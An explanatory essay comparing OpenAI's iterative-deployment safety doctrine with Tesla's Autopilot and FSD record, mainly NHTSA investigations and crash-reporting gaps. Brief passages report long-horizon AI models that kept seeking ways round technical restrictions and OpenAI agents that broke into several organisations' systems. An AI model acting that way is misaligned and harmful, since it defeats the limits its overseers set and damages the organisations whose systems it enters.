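# When learning from deployment works as a safety strategy: driver-assistance cars and frontier AI

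## What does it mean to treat deployment as a way of making AI safe?

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing a system in steps and using what happens in real use to make that system and its successors safer. In artificial intelligence, the term is used mostly by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which applies it to frontier AI (the most capable current general-purpose models and the products that run on them). Software companies have long released products early and patched them later because it is profitable. OpenAI also counts release as part of its safety work, arguing that some dangers appear only once large numbers of people use a system for their own purposes.

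Tesla has done something similar on public roads. Since 2015 it has sold software that steers its cars and controls their speed, and it has kept revising that software after sale. The record now spans more than a decade and includes crashes, federal investigations, recalls and lawsuits, most of them open to study. The record for frontier AI is shorter and less complete.

### OpenAI's case for learning by release

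The fullest statement of the doctrine is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025. It contrasts two views of how artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all the cognitive work a person can, will arrive. In the first, which OpenAI says it used to hold, AGI comes as a sudden leap from models that solve toy problems to one that changes the world. If that is right, developers can learn little from today's models about the one that matters. The best they can do is rehearse for it by treating each model with far more caution than its abilities seem to call for.

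OpenAI now expects a continuous series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, with the first AGI as one point in that series. On this view, the company writes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety." A developer who watches people misuse this year's model learns something about how they will misuse next year's, and can build safeguards while the stakes are still fairly low.

The doctrine combines several claims, and a reader could accept some and reject others. The most familiar is that testing before release has limits. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) says that the company can learn only so much in a laboratory, because it cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse its technology. There is some evidence for this. In June 2020 OpenAI began letting outside developers use its models through an API, a service that takes in requests while the model stays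 on the company's computers. After two years, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. The finding is modest and comes from a company with a commercial interest in releasing products, but it is relevant evidence because real use corrected a list of threats that was partly wrong.

OpenAI can watch for misuse and stop it because the model runs on the company's own computers. A developer that publishes an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, can't do either with the downloaded copies.

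OpenAI also holds that society needs time to adjust to AI, and that people adjust better to a series of gradually stronger systems than to a very strong one all at once. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, has since put more emphasis on this argument. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) describes a society that has to understand and absorb each level of capability in turn, and gives the example of using models that are good at hacking to secure critical infrastructure quickly. This benefit does not depend on the developer learning anything, since a release could help hospitals or banks prepare even if OpenAI fixed no faults because of it. The history of driver assistance offers little evidence about this benefit but a good deal about the testing claim.

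Both claims depend on the premise of continuity, especially the testing claim. If the next system differs a great deal from the current one, lessons from the current one may not transfer. OpenAI partly concedes this, calling insights from earlier models useful but not definitive for later ones. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, was less persuaded. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), he said that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them, and that some of OpenAI's systems might differ significantly from their predecessors.

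Another problem with the premise is that usefulness can grow smoothly while a particular kind of bad behaviour appears quite suddenly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped when they hit a technical restriction, whereas a model for long-running tasks often kept looking for a way round it. So even if progress is continuous in general, it may not be continuous in the respect that matters for a given danger.

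OpenAI still tests models before launch under the Preparedness Framework, its rules for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards a launch needs. It spent more than six months on the safety of GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. The 2025 statement also discusses future models whose risks outweigh their benefits, and suggests limiting them to secure settings or trusted users, or releasing only the tools they produce. The remaining dispute is over how a company should act when it has little evidence that a model is safe or dangerous.

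### GPT-2 and the burden of proof

OpenAI cites its handling of GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019, as an example of caution it has since abandoned. GPT-2 could write poetry and coherent prose, but it often drifted into nonsense after a few paragraphs. OpenAI at first withheld the full model and its source code, citing the risk of malicious use, and gave a few news outlets limited access to a demonstration version. It later released a partial version, and the full model some months after that. Many academic researchers thought the company had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. The 2025 statement describes the episode as outsized caution that made sense only under the old view, which expected a leap.

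Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, took part in the discussions about how to release GPT-2, and he objected publicly within days. He praised most of the document but wrote that it got the history wrong. He said OpenAI had released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step, which was "100% consistent" with what the company now calls iterative deployment, and that the decision had not depended at all on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. Nolan reports that Brundage was more worried that the retelling would help establish a burden of proof under which concerns count as alarmist and a company needs "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before it holds anything back. He called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

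Brundage seems to be right about the history, and OpenAI has moved some way towards his view. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quoted what looks like an earlier wording of the passage, in which OpenAI did not release GPT-2. In the current text, the company "initially" did not release it. In April 2026 Altman went further and credited the nervousness over GPT-2 with leading the company to discover iterative deployment, which is hard to reconcile with using GPT-2 as the example of the opposite approach.

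Altman still calls the worry misplaced in retrospect. He may be right, but the harmless outcome doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to be cautious at the time. Nobody in early 2019 knew what spammers and propagandists would do with a fluent text generator. A staged release let OpenAI find out while it could still stop, and such a release can succeed without turning up anything alarming.

It is harder to tell who bears the burden of proof, because the 2025 statement sets no standard of evidence and OpenAI's later statements differ. Altman promises to err on the side of caution under uncertainty and to relax constraints as evidence comes in. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also says that passing each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards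 are in place" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). Taken at face value, that puts the burden on the developer, as Brundage wanted. Downes, a writer on learning technology, thought the passage was a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

Less than two weeks earlier, Altman had defended the older position at a New York Times conference. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of several organisations, and he described the incidents as lessons. He said the only way the company knows to make the technology safe is to confront reality. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported these remarks in *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), its account of the Times's coverage.

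Some people who have done this work no longer accept deployment as a way of making AI safe. David Robinson helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches before resigning from OpenAI in 2026. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote in the *Atlantic*, calling for safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026). Objections like Robinson's rest on the argument that some failures leave no chance to try again.

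### Why cars are the test case

Like Robinson, OpenAI looks to older industries, naming aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles as models for its layered defences. Reactors and airliners need government approval before they enter service, so they are a poor test of learning from deployment. Cars are a better test because carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and no regulator has to approve driver-assistance software before customers use it in traffic.

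The Society of Automotive Engineers publishes a scale that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 2, the software controls both steering and speed, but the human driver must watch the road at all times and be ready to take over. Regulators call systems at Level 3 and above automated driving systems. In their mature form, these handle the whole driving task within set conditions, without the driver's involvement. Deploying a Level 2 system therefore always tests both the software and the driver supervising it, and either can fail.

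Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) are both Level 2 products, despite FSD's name. Autopilot, which reached customers in October 2015, keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead, and works best on highways. FSD attempts to drive the whole route, including city streets, where it makes turns and responds to traffic lights and stop signs. Tesla gave FSD to a small group of customers in 2020 and widened access over the next two years, a staged release much like GPT-2's. It now sells the product as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

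The comparison with AI is more than a loose analogy because of over-the-air updates, which are software changes that a carmaker sends wirelessly to cars already on the road. To fix a fault in an older model, a carmaker had to get each owner to bring the car to a workshop. Tesla can send new driving software remotely, and the owner's car may handle a junction differently the next morning. The cars also send back telemetry, which records how people use them and what happened. In much the same way, an AI company that hosts its own model can monitor the product in use and change it after release, for better or worse.

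Cars also have a regulator with powers over products already on sale, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates possible defects and oversees recalls. In a recall, the maker must by law notify owners of a safety defect and remedy it, which may be done with a software update. NHTSA often begins investigating after a small cluster of similar crashes. In September 2026, after five crashes into stopped vehicles, it opened an investigation of openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai that owners add to their cars. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that 11 people were injured.

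To find such clusters, NHTSA has to hear about the crashes. Before 2021 it had limited sources of timely notice, and these varied by manufacturer. That year it issued the Standing General Order, which requires the companies it names to report certain crashes. They must report a crash involving a Level 2 system if the system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of the crash and someone was killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user was struck, or an air bag went off. The 30-second window is needed because a driver may grab the wheel, or the software may switch itself off, just before impact. Companies must report more kinds of crash when an automated driving system was in use, including some that damaged only property. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that the agency has amended the order three times, most recently in 2025, when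 it set a five-day deadline for the most severe crashes and a monthly one for the rest.

The comparison between cars and AI is limited because driving is a single narrow task and nearly everyone agrees on what a crash is. A frontier model writes code, answers medical questions and carries out tasks online, and nobody has a complete list of its tasks, let alone of the ways it can fail at them. Learning from deployment could therefore work well for cars and still be only weak evidence that it will work for AI. Difficulties with cars are stronger evidence, since a problem that arises even with one well-defined task will probably arise with thousands. There are exceptions, because an AI company can sometimes see more of what its customers do than a carmaker can.

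### Six conditions for learning from use

For release to make a system safer, six things have to hold.

1. When the system fails, someone in a position to act must be able to see that it has failed.
2. No single failure may do so much harm that the lesson comes too late to be of use.
3. Investigators must be able to trace a harm to its cause, whether that lies in the software, the user or something else.
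4. The system must stay the same for long enough that its record describes the version people are using.
5. People outside the company must be able to check the data for themselves.
6. Someone must have the power to make the company fix a fault.

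## What has to happen between a failure and a working fix?

A failure leads to a safer system only after someone notices it, traces it to a cause, builds a fix, gets the fix to users and checks that it worked. This sequence is the learning loop. Until the fix arrives, people keep using the faulty version.

Carmakers usually learn of a driver-assistance failure from a driver's complaint, a crash report or telemetry. Engineers then have to work out whether the cameras missed something, the software misjudged it or the driver ignored a warning. The fix is normally new software, and if the system was trained on driving footage, engineers may have to collect more examples of the situation and retrain it. Over-the-air updates deliver the software quickly, although older cars may lack the hardware it needs. To check that the fix worked, engineers need to compare how often the failure happens per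 mile driven before and after the update. This step is the easiest to neglect, because the update has already shipped and complaints may be falling for other reasons.

### Why delay matters as much as the failure rate

A rough formula illustrates the harm that people suffer while a developer is learning. All the numbers below are invented.

harm while learning ≈ failure rate × use × severity × delay

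Here the failure rate is the number of failures per mile, and use (also called exposure) is the number of miles driven each month. Severity is the average harm from one failure. Delay is the total number of months the steps of the loop take.

Suppose a fault causes one crash in every 10 million miles, and the cars with that fault cover 50 million miles a month. That makes five crashes a month. If the developer needs six months to notice the pattern, two to trace it, two to build a repair, one to distribute it and one to check it, the fault causes 60 crashes over those 12 months.

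| | Crashes per month | Delay in months | Total crashes | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 12 | 60 | $2.4 million |
| Half the failure rate | 2.5 | 12 | 30 | $1.2 million |
| Half the delay | 5 | 6 | 30 | $1.2 million |
| Triple the failure rate, a quarter of the delay | 15 | 3 | 45 | $1.8 million |

Halving the delay reduces harm as much as halving the failure rate. A developer with much worse software can do less harm than a careful but slow one, as in the last row.

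The formula slightly overstates the harm when a repair works, because crashes stop once cars have the update and none occur during the month of checking. The correct total is then 55. If the repair fails, crashes continue through the checking and all of the next attempt.

A slow fix does more harm when use of the product is growing. If monthly mileage doubles after six months, a fault that causes 30 crashes in the first half of the year will cause 60 in the second. Fixing it after six months instead of twelve would prevent two thirds of the year's 90 crashes.

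The failure rate also affects the delay. Suppose investigators recognise a pattern only after five similar crashes. That takes one month at five crashes a month, and ten months at one crash every two months. Five crashes happen before anyone sees the pattern in both cases, so making the fault rarer does not reduce the harm at that stage. A way of noticing the fault before it causes a crash would reduce it.

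### Phantom braking, a case that suited the loop

Late in 2021, growing numbers of Tesla owners complained that their cars slowed suddenly on the highway with nothing in front of them, a problem that became known as phantom braking. In the document closing its investigation, NHTSA (2026) describes a typical event as a loss of 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often on a sunny day with shadows across the road. The braking happened while Autopilot, FSD or Tesla's adaptive cruise control was on. Drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override it, and the cars neither stopped completely nor left their lanes.

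NHTSA had 99 complaints by the end of 2021 and 314 by 16 February 2022, when it opened an investigation covering 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Tesla released software aimed at the problem that month and again in March. A plausible cause was Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from combining radar with cameras to using cameras alone, which fitted some of the behaviour in its complaint and field data.

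Incidents then fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026. It had counted about 25,900 reported incidents, excluding duplicates, and identified no collisions. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA announced the closure on 2 July.

Tesla released both updates within about four months of the first rise in complaints, while NHTSA took more than four years to reach a conclusion. Any benefit from the updates reached drivers in 2022, but the public had no official account of the results until 2026.

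This fault was very well suited to learning from use. It happened often, so a pattern emerged within weeks. Nearly every time, the driver was unhurt, knew that something had gone wrong and could complain about it. Drivers could also correct the fault by pressing a pedal. In the formula, the failure rate and the amount of use were high but the severity was very low, so even a long delay did limited harm.

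NHTSA also recently investigated incidents in which Tesla cars hit things while using Smart Summon, a feature that brings a parked car to its owner at low speed. Tesla responded with updates that improved how the cars detected obstacles, recognised blocked cameras and reacted to moving objects such as gates. NHTSA ended that investigation too, saying that the incidents were too few and too minor to justify further action (Insurance Journal, 2026).

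It is less clear how much of the fall in phantom braking came from Tesla's updates. NHTSA notes that complaints coincided with publicity, including a 2021 recall, news coverage and the opening of the investigation. Publicity may therefore explain some of the early peak in complaints, and some of the decline may have come from owners losing interest or getting used to the fault. NHTSA gives no annual figures for 2022 or 2023, the most useful years for judging the two updates, and it does not say which reports the later figures count.

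Even so, the fall is probably too large for publicity to explain all of it. NHTSA alone received 215 complaints in the first six and a half weeks of 2022. The figure for all of 2024 was 45, and if that includes reports to Tesla as well as complaints to NHTSA, the drop is even steeper. Something probably did improve, though the improvement may owe as much to the many other software updates Tesla has released since March 2022.

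NHTSA also based the closure on what it called "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It made no finding that the repair had worked, and it said that closing the file did not rule out a safety defect.

Two later crashes are a reason to take that reservation seriously. In October 2025, two Tesla drivers died, one in Florida and one in Arizona, after other vehicles rear-ended their cars, which had stopped in live freeway lanes. According to Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, Tesla's own reports to NHTSA list driver assistance as verified to be on in both cases. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, matched local news coverage of the Arizona crash to a redacted filing and found that the weather was clear and Tesla had recorded no unusual road conditions.

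Nobody outside Tesla knows why the cars stopped, because the company redacted its description of each crash. Both cars were 2020 models, which the phantom braking investigation did not cover, and the drivers in that investigation described their cars slowing briefly, never stopping completely. The deaths may well be unrelated to phantom braking, but the good record of cars that slowed for a second or two is not evidence of how dangerous a full stop is.

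### Glare, fog and dust, a case that did not

On the day it announced the end of the phantom braking case, NHTSA sent Tesla a 24-part request for information about a more dangerous fault. FSD relies on cameras alone to detect the road, and low sun, fog or airborne dust can obscure their view. Tesla's software is supposed to detect this and warn the driver to take over. NHTSA suspects that it often fails to detect the problem or warns the driver too late.

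The investigation goes back to a fatal crash on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began work on an update the next day, according to the agency's summary at the end of the first stage of its inquiry (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA does not explain the seven-month gap in the summary. The dates suggest, but don't prove, that Tesla started on a repair as soon as it recognised what kind of crash this was. If so, most of the early delay was the time Tesla took to recognise this, which faster engineering would not have shortened.

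NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after four crash reports. By March 2026 it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, and it raised the case to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage that typically comes before a recall. Over the same period, the number of cars in the investigation grew from about 2.4 million to about 3.2 million, partly because Tesla kept selling new ones. Not all of these cars necessarily use FSD, but the increase shows how exposure can grow during an investigation.

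NHTSA learned of none of the nine crashes through owners' complaints. It learned of two from Tesla and the other seven from news coverage or reports under the Standing General Order. In the phantom braking case, owners had sent the agency 1,182 complaints. This difference makes sense because drivers notice whenever a car brakes for a shadow, but a car that can no longer detect the road and gives no warning may seem to be driving normally until it hits something.

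Tesla may have missed some crashes. It told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD on. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. The count of nine is therefore better read as a minimum, and nobody can calculate a reliable failure rate from it.

Tesla's own analysis was that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it at the time. Even if we generously assume it would have prevented all three, six would still have happened. In the invented example above, a repair that prevented a third of the crashes would leave 40 more over the next 12-month round of the loop. Partial repairs are normal in engineering and worth having, but a developer that ships one has to know it is partial and start the loop again at once.

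When NHTSA (2026) opened the engineering analysis, it raised concerns about the warning software "both as originally deployed and later updated" and listed six recent incidents that might be related. Almost 21 months after work on the update began, the agency still did not know when Tesla had sent it out or which cars had it. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell which crashes happened before the repair and which happened after.

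Many of the questions in NHTSA's letter to Tesla of 2 July 2026 are about this missing check (NHTSA, 2026). The agency asked how much Tesla had expected each change to reduce the crash rate, and how much it actually did. It asked for monthly mileage under FSD, Autopilot and manual driving, which is needed to calculate a rate. It also asked for the tests behind Tesla's claim, on an April 2025 earnings call, that a new technique called direct photon counting eliminated the camera's trouble with glare. Tesla had until 12 August to reply. When NHTSA sent the letter, 31 months after the fatal crash, it still could not say whether the repair worked.

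Some of NHTSA's questions concern changes that may have made matters worse. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of the warning that FSD's performance had degraded from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked why, and whether Tesla had studied how this affected drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to step in. Tesla may have had a good reason, such as that drivers learn to ignore alarms that go off too often. But the case is about warnings that come too late or not at all, so Tesla needs some evidence to justify making this one less noticeable.

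NHTSA also asked about any changes since April 2023 meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and what Tesla had given up to make them. The two cases are linked because software that needs stronger evidence of an obstacle before braking is less likely to brake for a shadow but more likely to miss a car hidden in glare. Unless the software gets better at telling obstacles from shadows, fixing one problem tends to make the other worse. Owners complain loudly about needless braking but rarely about hazards their car failed to detect, so a company that chooses fixes based on complaints could easily make the more dangerous error more common. There is no public evidence that Tesla did this.

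Tesla has kept releasing new versions in the meantime. In November 2026 it began sending FSD V15 to early-access users, and it says critical interventions by drivers have fallen 25-fold. Nedelea notes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla gives no baseline for that comparison. Even with a baseline, an overall figure would not show whether the problem with glare and fog is fixed, because drivers can intervene only against dangers they notice.

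### Trial and error, and what it costs to change course

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a general argument for learning this way in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He compared anticipation, which means predicting harms and preventing them, with resilience, which means coping with harms once they appear and learning from them. Wildavsky thought modern societies relied far too much on anticipation. He argued that most predicted dangers never arrive, and that money spent guarding against them can't be spent on the ones that do. He also held that the same technologies bring both risks and safety, so a society that forbids any trial without a guarantee against error gives up improvements it could have found only by trying.

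This argument fits phantom braking well, and also OpenAI's discovery that people misused its API in ways other than those it had feared most. But Wildavsky wanted trials small enough to reveal mistakes before they built up, and he accepted that anticipation is better when a danger is predictable and people know what to do about it.

Glare comes close to meeting that test. Every driver has driven in low sun and fog, and a company that gives up radar has an obvious reason to check how well its cameras work in those conditions. NHTSA has requested everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the company's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras. The title proves very little, but if the document describes the problem clearly, it will be hard to defend the crashes on the grounds that they revealed something nobody could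 have known beforehand.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He advised favoring technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply, because nobody can count on foreseeing the mistakes.

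Over-the-air updates go some way towards meeting that standard, because software stays cheap to change even after millions of people have bought it. But Tesla chose to rely on cameras in mid-2021, before most of the evidence about glare existed, and has since built millions of cars around that choice. An update can change how those cars interpret their camera images, but it can't install a radar. Even the newer glare software may not run on every car, and NHTSA has had to ask Tesla which hardware versions can use it.

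## How do developers and regulators find out that a driver-assistance system has failed?

Carmakers and regulators learn about driver-assistance failures from data sent by cars, owners' complaints, police reports, news stories, lawsuits and legally required reports. Nobody has a full count of these failures, and each source picks up some kinds much better than others.

### Automatic messages from the car

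A Tesla can automatically send crash data to the company almost at once, and the data usually show whether Autopilot was on. But many crashes never trigger a transmission. NHTSA examined this problem during its long investigation of Autopilot (EA22002), which led to a recall in December 2023.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains that Tesla largely receives data only on crashes that set off a pyrotechnic device: an air bag, a pretensioner that tightens the seat belt, or a mechanism in the hood that reduces the impact on a pedestrian. In national data for 2021, air bags went off in only 18 percent of police-recorded crashes. The share of Autopilot crashes that set off one of these devices may well be higher, because people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where impacts tend to be harder, and because a pretensioner can fire when the air bags do not. Even so, a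 reporting system that depends on these devices will miss many crashes.

Automatic crash reporting can also miss severe crashes. A car's report gets through only if the car has a mobile signal and the crash has not damaged the antenna. NHTSA found that some Teslas had crashed with Autopilot on and sent no report to the company. It concluded that Tesla does not know about every Autopilot crash, or even every severe one.

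Most of the rivals NHTSA questioned know less than Tesla about their cars' crashes, because they rely mainly on customers to file a claim and only then collect information or inspect the car. As an invented example, suppose two makers each have 100 serious crashes with driver assistance on. One hears about 80 of them from its cars, and the other hears about 20 from its customers. If we compared only those totals, the first maker's system would look four times as dangerous. NHTSA warns readers of its crash data about this problem and says the reports are not a representative sample of all crashes.

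Tesla's defenders can fairly make the same point, but NHTSA concluded that better telemetry did not fully explain why Tesla's crash reports differed from its rivals'. NHTSA also examined how individual crashes happened, rather than relying on crash counts, and found a pattern of Teslas hitting things that an attentive driver would have seen in time.

### What people notice and report

Owners' complaints revealed phantom braking but none of the nine glare crashes. Complaints seem to be a good way to find out about traffic violations. When NHTSA wrote to Tesla about FSD running red lights and entering oncoming lanes, it had 62 complaints, 4 media reports and 14 reports under the Standing General Order. A car that runs a red light at an empty junction alarms its driver but does not crash, so NHTSA would probably never hear of it without a complaint. Complaints are no help when the driver dies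 in the crash.

Police reports cover many of the crashes that cars don't report automatically, including fatal ones. An officer can see that a car has hit a truck, but may have only the driver's word for whether software was steering. Makers that rely on customers to report crashes have the same problem. If the customer doesn't mention that the system was on, and the car kept no record of it, the maker has no reason to connect the crash with driver assistance.

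Journalists and people posting videos find failures that are dramatic or easy to film, and they seem to have had a surprising amount of influence inside Tesla. Reuters (2026) interviewed nine former Tesla data labellers, who had watched video from customers' cars and marked what the software did well or badly. Four former employees said that managers often started new projects because of news reports or social media posts showing FSD making mistakes. One project on sunlight began after a video showed light reflecting off a passenger's watch, blinding a camera and shutting down FSD. Another followed news reports of cars failing to stop at railway crossings. Tesla apparently needed outsiders to show it which failures to look for, even though it had far more footage than any reporter.

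Members of the public can also petition NHTSA. In September 2026 one petitioner alleged that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones, and sent three video links as evidence. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records no crashes, but the agency opened a review to decide whether to investigate. This petition concerns robotaxis, which are meant to drive themselves, but anyone can also petition about cars with driver-assistance systems.

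Lawsuits are usually the slowest channel. They can force a company to hand over records that nobody else has obtained, but few people sue unless someone has died or been badly hurt. A settlement can also end the case before the public learns much. Tesla has settled several cases over serious crashes without disclosing the terms.

### What the law makes companies report

Older federal rules were poorly suited to finding these failures. Manufacturers reported deaths and injuries only once a quarter, and only when someone had claimed that a defect was involved. The reports did not identify cars with Level 2 systems, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*.

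The Standing General Order closed much of that gap in 2021. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) counts information from any source as "notice" of a crash, including news reports, customer claims and lawsuits, and a company has to report an alleged crash even if it has not verified the facts. This applies even if the car hit nothing itself but its steering or braking allegedly contributed to someone else's collision. An air bag deploying in any of the vehicles involved is enough to trigger a report. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

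The order's 30-second window also covers failed attempts to switch the system on. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) defends the window's length partly on the grounds that drivers can be confused about whether they or the car are in control. Tesla uses five seconds in its own safety statistics, according to Reuters. In its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA identified 55 crashes in which the driver seemed to have switched off the automatic steering by accident, and 43 of these crashes happened less than five seconds later. A five-second window would have caught those 43 but could have missed up to 12 others.

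The latest amendment took effect on 16 June 2025. For Level 2 systems, it changed the deadlines and removed one of the triggers:

| Result of the crash | Before | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, or someone taken to hospital | Report within one day | Report within five days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Report within one day | Report within five days |
| Air bag deployed, none of the above | Report within five days | Report within five days |
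| Vehicle towed away, none of the above | Report within five days | No report required |

NHTSA had a sensible reason for relaxing the one-day deadline. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays to meet it, while the agency's own follow-up often did not start for several days. The more important change is that a Level 2 maker no longer has to report a crash that leaves a car too damaged to drive if no air bag went off and nobody went to hospital. This also makes the totals hard to compare over time, because the new rules will account for part of any fall after June 2025.

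NHTSA now expects about 3,700 initial reports of Level 2 crashes a year. The current order runs for three years from April 2025, but the agency also needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to collect the reports. It last received a three-year approval in March 2023 and asked for another in May 2026. By then it had received 14 public comments on the renewal, many proposing changes. NHTSA kept the order as it was, but it plans to make the order a permanent regulation and says it will keep considering the length of the window as it does so.

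The order leaves out three things that would help people judge how safe these systems are. Companies do not have to report how many miles their customers drove with the system on, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports. They also do not have to report near misses, since the order defines a crash as a physical impact, or traffic violations that do not lead to a crash. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold the written account of a crash, as Tesla did for the two freeway deaths that Popa described.

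NHTSA responds that the order is "an early-warning mechanism" for finding defects, and that it did not design the order to compare companies' technologies. It says that requiring companies to report near misses would add to their burden, and that it can ask for mileage once it has opened an investigation, as it did in the glare case. The agency also rejected proposals for independent checks on the reports, because waiting for verification would delay information it wants while the evidence is fresh.

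This is a reasonable defence of the order as a way for NHTSA to decide what to investigate, but it is weaker on near misses. If a car repeatedly fails to detect pedestrians and its drivers keep stopping it in time, those incidents are early warnings. The order does not alert NHTSA to the problem until a driver stops the car too late.

### Tesla's late reports

A reporting rule also depends on the company knowing what happened. On 19 August 2025 NHTSA opened AQ25002, an "audit query" into whether Tesla was complying with the order. Tesla had reported crashes several months or more after they happened, although most of the reports were due within one or five days of the company learning about the crash. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists 123 reports, many of which had arrived in a single batch.

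Tesla blamed its delays in reporting crashes on a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Whether it violated the order depends partly on when it first had notice of each crash, because the deadline runs from then. If a car fails to send a message and nobody else tells Tesla about the crash, Tesla can report it months later without violating the order.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter dated 25 September, cites preliminary information that faulty communication modules in the cars may have affected some reports. It also asks about outages in Tesla's databases and telemetry. The agency had received information about customer claims alleging crashes with Autopilot or FSD on, and it suspected that Tesla might not have reported some of them.

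A second version of the letter, which NHTSA sent on 10 October, adds that some of the data sources Tesla used to find reportable crashes had not been identifying them as intended. Tesla had started reviewing the older data. The letter also lists how Tesla said it had learned of some of the crashes, including through a data privacy request and an employee mentioning a crash aloud. Tesla has extensive telemetry, so it is odd that it learned in these ways of crashes that federal rules require it to report.

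NHTSA had also read a news article in which Tesla blamed a drunk driver for a crash that killed four people and denied that its self-driving software was at fault. The agency asked why Tesla had not reported the crash, and how it handles complaints and lawsuits that its telemetry does not support. Tesla may have had a good answer, such as records showing that the software was off. But if a company dismisses allegations whenever its own data do not confirm them, its reports will leave out crashes that its telemetry missed.

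Tesla sent an initial response on 21 November 2025. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts secret permanently, arguing that competitors could learn from its methods for identifying and investigating incidents. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion since then, so the public still has only Tesla's claim that the problem is fixed.

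Tesla's explanation may well be true. If so, the company's crash reporting was faulty for months, even though it has better telemetry than most of its rivals. Tesla also admitted to labelling gaps in the glare case.

### Near misses that only the company sees

The former labellers told Reuters about a team in Palo Alto, informally called the "trauma team", that worked on near misses with pedestrians. Its members needed special permission to view the footage, which engineers guarded closely, though some clips reached other teams. Two former employees said they had seen drivers take over at the last second when FSD failed to recognise people in crosswalks. Two others remembered videos from 2025 in which cars using FSD nearly hit children.

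If these accounts are right, Tesla knew about some dangerous failures that nobody outside the company could count. No car hit anyone in these incidents, so the Standing General Order did not apply. A driver could have complained to NHTSA, but a pedestrian might not have known that software was driving.

Reuters did not see the videos, and Tesla did not respond to its detailed questions. The accounts are also weak evidence of how common these failures are, because labellers watch clips that someone has already chosen. They do reflect well on Tesla in one respect, since a developer should study near misses to fix faults before they kill someone. A maker that waits for customers to file claims can't do this.

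Outsiders cannot tell how seriously the company takes what it finds. Five of the former employees said that clips regularly showed FSD speeding, and that engineers and others above them treated this as a low priority. The company may have had more urgent problems, but no regulator or independent researcher could review that choice.

A company may also have evidence of a failure without knowing it, because no one has reviewed the data yet. In the traffic-violation investigation, Tesla told NHTSA in early 2026 that it still had 8,313 records to review by hand. It could review about 300 a day and asked for five more weeks.

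### How the worst cases can disappear

The failures that a developer sees depend on two things:

failures seen = failures that happen × share that reach the developer

A falling count can therefore mean that the system has become safer or that a smaller share of failures is being reported. A rising count can mean that the company has repaired its telemetry. The share reported also varies with the kind of failure, which can be more misleading than an undercount that was the same for every kind.

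In another invented example, ten cars crash because of the same fault. Six crashes are moderate, and all six cars send a message to the developer. The other four are violent, and only one of those cars still has a working antenna. The developer therefore learns of seven crashes but misses three of the four worst. If it judges the fault by the reports it received, it will underestimate how severe the crashes are and may put off the repair.

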